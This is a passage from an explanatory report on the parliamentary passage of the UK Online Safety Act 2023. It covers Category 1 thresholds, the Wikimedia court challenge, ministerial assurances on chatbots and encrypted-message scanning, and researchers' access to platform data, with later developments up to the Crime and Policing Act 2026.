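| Ofcom's general duties | Remove the words "presented by content" | Remove only "content on", leaving a reference to harm presented by services |
| Animal torture | Review existing offences within six months | Make causing unnecessary suffering to an animal a priority offence |
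| Category 1 | Conditions on user numbers or functionality | The same, with technical changes |

Kidron won her biggest concessions on risk assessment. In the example of the 12-year-old, the company now had to consider the functions that allowed the man to find and message her. The wording on autoplay also covered how long children spend on a service, which answered part of the argument about compulsive use. But the text described design as something that "affects the level of risk", whereas peers had described features as harmful in themselves.

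The Commons rejected the two further duties on user-to-user services because the Bill "already makes sufficient provision". Companies did have a general duty to reduce the risks that their assessments identified, so assessing a dangerous function should lead to action. But this depends on companies assessing risks honestly and thoroughly, and on Ofcom being ready to challenge poor assessments. The concern in 2026 that Ofcom had paid too little attention to design suggests Kidron had reason to want a separate duty.

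The government's version of the animal torture amendment was quicker than Merron's because it named the offence without waiting for a review. Parkinson said that encouraging or assisting the offence would count too. Peers had also wanted the review to consider the sharing of content, which the government's version might not always cover, since someone who passes on an old video does not necessarily cause or encourage cruelty. But the review could only have identified existing offences, so Merron gave up little by supporting the government's version.

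MPs kept Morgan's change almost intact. They tidied the wording and adjusted Ofcom's list of services approaching Category 1, because a service could now qualify without reaching any user threshold. Davies-Jones welcomed a move towards categorising services by risk and recalled that ministers had rejected a similar cross-party amendment in May 2022. Scully still expected only the highest-risk services to be in Category 1. Parkinson told peers on 19 September that the government did not expect to apply the duties to large companies with very limited functionalities.

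Peers accepted the whole package that day without a division. Stevenson had suggested at second reading that the two sides might avoid ping-pong, and Parkinson admitted he had doubted it was possible. The government had lost three votes, but the Houses settled those disagreements in only one exchange. The Bill received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023 and became the *Online Safety Act 2023*.

### What ministers did with the Category 1 power

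The choice that Morgan had won for ministers passed to a Labour government after the general election of July 2024. Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State, followed Ofcom's advice in regulations that took effect in February 2025. A service falls into Category 1 if it has a system that recommends content and more than 34 million monthly users in the UK, or more than 7 million if users can also forward or share other people's posts.

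Both routes combine size with functionality, so the regulations do not use the option that Amendment 245 created. The hypothetical forum would remain outside Category 1, however dangerous its members' posts. Ministers argued that the Act required them to consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads on a service, and that Ofcom's evidence on this supported the combined test. They added that small sites still had duties on illegal content and children's safety, an argument Parkinson had made in 2023 before the House voted against him.

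In February 2025 Clement-Jones put down a motion regretting that the regulations left out small, high-risk platforms and calling on the government to withdraw the regulations. A regret motion lets peers record their objection without blocking regulations. The Lords can reject regulations but very rarely do, which limits the value of the parliamentary approval that Parkinson had offered.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, challenged the regulations in the High Court. It feared that Wikipedia would fall into Category 1 and have to offer identity checks to its volunteers, many of whom edit anonymously for their safety. If users could then filter out unverified editors, vandals might stop those editors from correcting vandalism. Mr Justice Johnson dismissed the claim in August 2025. Ofcom had not yet decided whether Wikipedia met the thresholds, and the judge stressed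 that his ruling did not permit rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia's work. He said that if Ofcom did put Wikipedia in Category 1, ministers might have to consider changing the regulations or creating an exemption.

Wikipedia has duties under the Act whatever its category. As Smith pointed out in November 2026, Ofcom counts collaborative encyclopaedias among the user-to-user services it regulates. In 2023 Parkinson had warned that Morgan's "or" might bring large public-interest sites into Category 1. Wikimedia went to court over regulations that kept the "and", because recommending and sharing content are so common that a very large site can meet both conditions without resembling a social network.

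## Assurances on AI chatbots, encryption and researchers' access to data

Peers got few changes to the bill's text on AI chatbots, encrypted messages and researchers' access to platforms' data, and had to rely largely on Parkinson's assurances.

### What an assurance is worth in law

Courts can sometimes use a minister's speech to interpret a statute, although the speech is not law. In *Pepper v Hart* (1993), teachers at a private school disputed how much tax they owed on the reduced fees they paid for their sons. The tax legislation had two possible readings, and the teachers won because a minister had told MPs in 1976 that it had the meaning more favourable to them. Since that ruling, courts may consult a clear statement by a Bill's minister or other promoter if the legislation is ambiguous or obscure, or would have an absurd result. An assurance cannot override the plain meaning of the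 text.

An assurance does not bind Ofcom either, because it has to apply the Act that Parliament passed. A later government may take a different view of what the Act should do.

Baroness Harding seems to have had this in mind on 25 May 2023, when she introduced an amendment on AI for Baroness Kidron, who was away. She expected Parkinson to say that the Bill already covered everything in the amendment. If so, she wanted him to explain how, in enough detail that "a future court of law can clearly understand it", according to Parallel Parliament. Otherwise she would ask the House to add it to the Bill.

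### Parkinson on chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the Bill was already in Parliament. In February 2023 a peer asked whether the Bill covered ChatGPT and Bard, Google's rival chatbot, and how the government would hold the companies responsible if children or vulnerable people were likely to use such software. Parkinson's written answer of 17 February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), named neither product. He wrote that the Bill was "technology-neutral" and covered search services with AI features, as well as content from AI bots that interacted with users' content, such as bots on Twitter. He did not address one-to-one conversations with a chatbot, the ordinary way of using ChatGPT.

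Kidron's Amendment 125 would have treated machine-generated content as user-generated if producing or using it involved interacting with users' content, if it took the form of a user, if it was illegal or on the Bill's lists of content harmful to children, or if a user had prompted it in any way, "however minimal". Almost every chatbot reply meets the last condition. But a chatbot whose replies only one person could see might still have fallen outside the Bill, because a user-to-user service has to let users encounter one another's content.

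Baroness Fox thought the amendment would favour large technology companies, which could afford the lawyers and engineers needed to comply. She also warned that British users might lose access to new products, pointing out that Bard was not then available in the European Union.

Parkinson replied that clause 49(4)(b) already dealt with bots. Under that clause, a bot on a user-to-user service could count as a user if it interacted with users' content and the provider did not control it. He gave the first four examples below, and the fifth follows from his explanation.

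| Example | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious bot abuses people on a social network | Yes | It interacts with users, and the network does not control it |
| Someone posts text from ChatGPT on a social network | Yes | A user has shared it, so it counts like any other post |
| A search engine uses AI | Yes | The duties on search services apply |
| A company's own customer service bot answers questions | No | The provider controls the bot |
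| A companion chatbot talks to one person alone | Generally no | The provider controls the bot, and no other user encounters its replies |

Parkinson defended the exclusion of customer service bots, arguing that they were low risk and that regulating them would be disproportionate. This is sensible for a bot that tracks parcels. But the exclusion depends on who controls a bot, regardless of how dangerous it is, so it also covers a companion bot designed to keep a lonely teenager talking.

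Harding replied that she did not understand the technical difference between a customer service bot and any other kind, and worried that the Bill might leave out other bots in future. She withdrew the amendment, saying that Parkinson's words had encouraged her, but asked for further talks before report stage.

According to Parallel Parliament, Parkinson told peers that platforms such as the metaverse, where users meet as avatars, were "firmly in scope". He also said that AI-generated child sexual abuse material was illegal and that platforms would have to remove it. Lord Knight asked how a platform should judge whether a bot's post was illegal when the offence depended on someone's intentions. Parkinson said the platform should consider the intentions of whoever could be assumed to control the bot. When Knight asked about a bot that was out of control, Parkinson offered to go through worked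 examples with him and officials.

The government did change the text on AI-generated pornography. On 6 July, Parkinson moved amendments to Part 5 of the Bill, which covers services that publish their own pornography. He thought Part 5 already applied to AI, but the amendments put this beyond doubt. If a provider made a generative bot available and it displayed pornography, the provider would have to check users' ages. Someone who controlled a bot that generated pornography could also count as the provider of a service. For other material, however, a provider's control of a bot kept the bot's output outside the Bill.

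Harding asked whether the amendments would cover harm from Snapchat's AI bot, which many teenagers were then learning to use, or only pornography. She also mentioned a bot that had answered a 15-year-old's question about having sex with a 30-year-old without saying that it would be a crime. Parkinson's reply, as recorded by Parallel Parliament (2023), did not mention either example. He said that a text-only bot would fall outside Part 5 because written pornography posed limited risks, and that the amendments would not affect other AI-generated content.

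The amendments therefore did nothing about either of Harding's examples, although Parkinson never said so directly. Lord Stevenson asked in the same debate why the government had dealt only with pornography. The Bishop of Oxford asked whether the Bill was now sufficiently future-proof. Parkinson replied that the changes "certainly help" but that the subject would need constant scrutiny.

Lord Clement-Jones raised the gap again on 12 July. Knight illustrated it with a virtual bar in which the provider creates characters to keep the first customers company until enough real people arrive. Parkinson said the Bill did not regulate content that providers published themselves, apart from pornography, because they were already liable for what they published. Kidron asked what mechanism made them liable, and Parkinson promised to write to peers.

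Five days later, Baroness Finlay, a crossbencher, asked about machine-generated content that did not come from a user. Parkinson had already told peers that the criminal law was the best way to deal with services that published their own illegal content, according to Parallel Parliament's *213 Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay debates* (2023). He again promised details in writing. But the criminal law does not cover lawful material that harms children, such as a chatbot's praise for extreme dieting. Most serious offences also require a person with a guilty state of mind, who may be hard to find when software wrote the words.

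Parkinson's statements on provider-controlled bots were clear enough for a court to use if it found the clause ambiguous. Unfortunately for the peers who had asked for them, the statements would mostly help a chatbot company argue that it had no duties.

### The law on chatbots since 2023

In an open letter to companies in November 2024, Ofcom interpreted the Act much as Parkinson had. It said the Act covered services on which users could share AI-generated content or chatbots they had made, AI tools that searched several websites or databases, and tools that could generate pornography. A chatbot with none of these features, used by one person alone, remained outside the Act.

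Products can cross this line as companies add features. ChatGPT gained web search in 2024, which gave Ofcom a reason to treat at least part of it as a search service. In November 2025 a minister told MPs that the Act covered chatbots "that involve live search and user-to-user engagement", according to Westminster Brief. The minister added that the government was reviewing the Act's scope and that the Secretary of State had commissioned work on it.

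Peers discussed the subject in debate on the Crime and Policing Bill. One described Replika, a companion app that gives each user a personalised character with an avatar and a voice. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, the peer reports advice that such an app is not a user-to-user service if it creates content for one user who cannot forward it to another. The peer said 2% of children aged nine to 17 had used Replika and 18% had heard of it. The share of users is small, but Replika is only one of many such apps. A supporter of Kidron's amendments on chatbots asked how the position could have stayed ambiguous for so long (Parallel Parliament).

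The ambiguity arose partly because a chatbot may search the web for one response and compose the next without searching. Parkinson's explanation in May 2023 had suggested the answer for the central case, a companion chatbot used alone.

Kidron tabled several amendments to the new Bill. One, debated on 2 March 2026, would have required online services, including generative AI models, to assess the risk that people could use them to create child sexual abuse images. Providers already regulated under the Online Safety Act would have had to tell Ofcom about any risk they found within two working days (Parallel Parliament). On 18 March she proposed making it an offence to supply a chatbot that produced certain dangerous content, such as tactics for a terrorist attack, or to supply one without assessing that risk. The maximum sentence would have been five years in prison.

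The government instead proposed Amendment 429B, which gave the Secretary of State power to bring AI services under the Online Safety Act through regulations. Kidron objected that the amendment did not define a chatbot, dealt only with illegal harms and had nothing on enforcement. Its wording covered any internet service capable of generating AI content, but officials had told her that ministers meant to narrow this later. The officials could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search.

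Kidron's most serious criticism was of the restriction to illegal harms. If regulations applied only to illegal content, a companion chatbot could still expose a child to lawful material that a social network would have to keep from them. She also answered the argument Parkinson made in 2023 about the criminal law. She said the police do not recognise a chatbot as a person, so when one entraps a child there is "no perpetrator to pursue".

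The minister replied that the government shared her aim and needed time to consult and get the rules right, and that the House could reject the regulations (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). A broad power has advantages for a technology that changes this quickly, and a loosely defined criminal offence could catch useful products. But ministers would choose which chatbots to cover, and peers can only accept or reject regulations as a whole.

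The Bill is now the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Under the government's approach, online safety duties will cover a companion chatbot that only one person can use, without search or pornography, once ministers make regulations that include it. The 2023 Act's duties already cover chatbots with search or sharing features.

### Encrypted messages

Clause 122 allowed Ofcom to order a company to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. Ofcom could also use the power against terrorism material, but only where users had posted it publicly.

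The dispute concerned apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, which use end-to-end encryption. The sender's device scrambles each message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it, so the company cannot read it. To scan messages, a company would have to weaken the encryption or install software on users' phones that checked messages before the app encrypted them. Child protection groups wanted the power because abusers use private messages to share images and contact children. The companies and privacy campaigners argued that any way around the encryption could expose everyone's messages to criminals and hostile governments.

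In the May debate, Fox said peers saw only the dangers of AI, yet had shown "great enthusiasm" for using it to scan private messages. She warned that such software could wrongly flag innocent people.

The government made one procedural concession, which was that Ofcom would have to obtain a report from a "skilled person" before issuing a notice. This expert could advise on whether a particular technology was suitable for the service. The report gives Ofcom better information, but the expert cannot veto its decision. Peers who wanted to go further forced a vote on Amendment 258ZA and lost by 178 to 70, in the only division the government won at report stage.

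Parkinson gave his main assurance on 6 September, at third reading. He said Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum standards of accuracy, and could not require it if no suitable technology existed. Lord Moylan asked him to point to the words about technical feasibility in clause 122, which contained none. Parkinson replied that the clause required accuracy and privacy safeguards, and repeated that Ofcom could not order companies to use technology that did not meet those requirements.

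Moylan was right about the wording, though Parkinson had a reasonable argument that Ofcom could not order a company to use accredited technology if nothing had met the standard for accreditation. But that standard measures how accurately software identifies abuse material, so a program that scans messages on a phone might meet it and still defeat the purpose of encryption. A court would consult Parkinson's statement only if it found the clause ambiguous, and the absence of a feasibility test may not be enough to make it so. Ofcom's legal duties to act proportionately and respect privacy probably protect users better than the assurance.

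Parkinson also said that, where no suitable technology existed, Ofcom could require companies to use their best endeavours to develop or find some. This weakened his assurance, because Ofcom could still tell a company to work on a way of scanning encrypted messages, even if the company did not have to scan them now. He insisted that the government's position on child sexual abuse "remains firm", and his statement did not remove the power.

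In his last speech on the Bill, Moylan said everybody knew Ofcom could not do what clause 122 allowed without breaching end-to-end encryption. If a company said it had done its best and Ofcom did not believe it, Ofcom or the courts would settle the matter. He thought Parliament should have decided the matter itself, since so many people now regarded private communication as a right (Parallel Parliament).

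The clause became section 121 of the Act. Ofcom began consulting on the accuracy standards in December 2024, and the Secretary of State must approve them before Ofcom can require the use of accredited technology. Ofcom does not appear to have issued a notice under the power, so no court has had to decide how much legal weight Parkinson's assurance carries.

### Researchers' access to data

Independent researchers need information from platforms to find out what users see and whether safety measures work. Companies decide how much to share and can withdraw access when the findings embarrass them. Lord Bethell wanted the Bill to let the Secretary of State set rules on access. His other amendments would have let Ofcom appoint approved researchers and required it to write a code of practice.

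The Bill already required Ofcom to report on researchers' access to data within two years. On 17 July 2023 Parkinson shortened this to 18 months and required Ofcom to publish guidance afterwards, although companies would not have to follow it. Bethell had asked for a report within six months, but Parkinson said Ofcom could not manage that alongside its work on illegal content and child safety.

Parkinson called Bethell's proposed power "premature". He said the evidence was at an early stage and the government would need to define carefully who counted as a researcher, so that bad actors could not exploit the system. Clement-Jones pointed out that the government had just accepted a similar power over app stores. He thought the six weeks before third reading were enough to draft a general power. Kidron added that the European Union was already working out a system under its Digital Services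 Act. Parkinson had a fair point about sensitive data, but Bethell's power would have let ministers wait for Ofcom's report before using it, and would not have committed them to a particular system.

Parkinson promised Bethell that the government would explore the issue and report back on whether researchers needed further measures. If they did, it would consider using other legislation, such as the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill then before Parliament. That Bill fell when Sunak called the 2024 general election.

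Labour took up the idea in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets the Secretary of State make regulations requiring online services to provide information for independent research into online safety. The power is close to the one Bethell had proposed two years earlier. Parkinson's promise had left open the possibility of access but could not oblige the next government to act, and Bethell, Kidron and others had continued to press for it. Researchers gain a right to information only through the regulations, which must also define who counts as a researcher and how users' privacy will be protected. Parkinson had given these two problems as reasons to wait.
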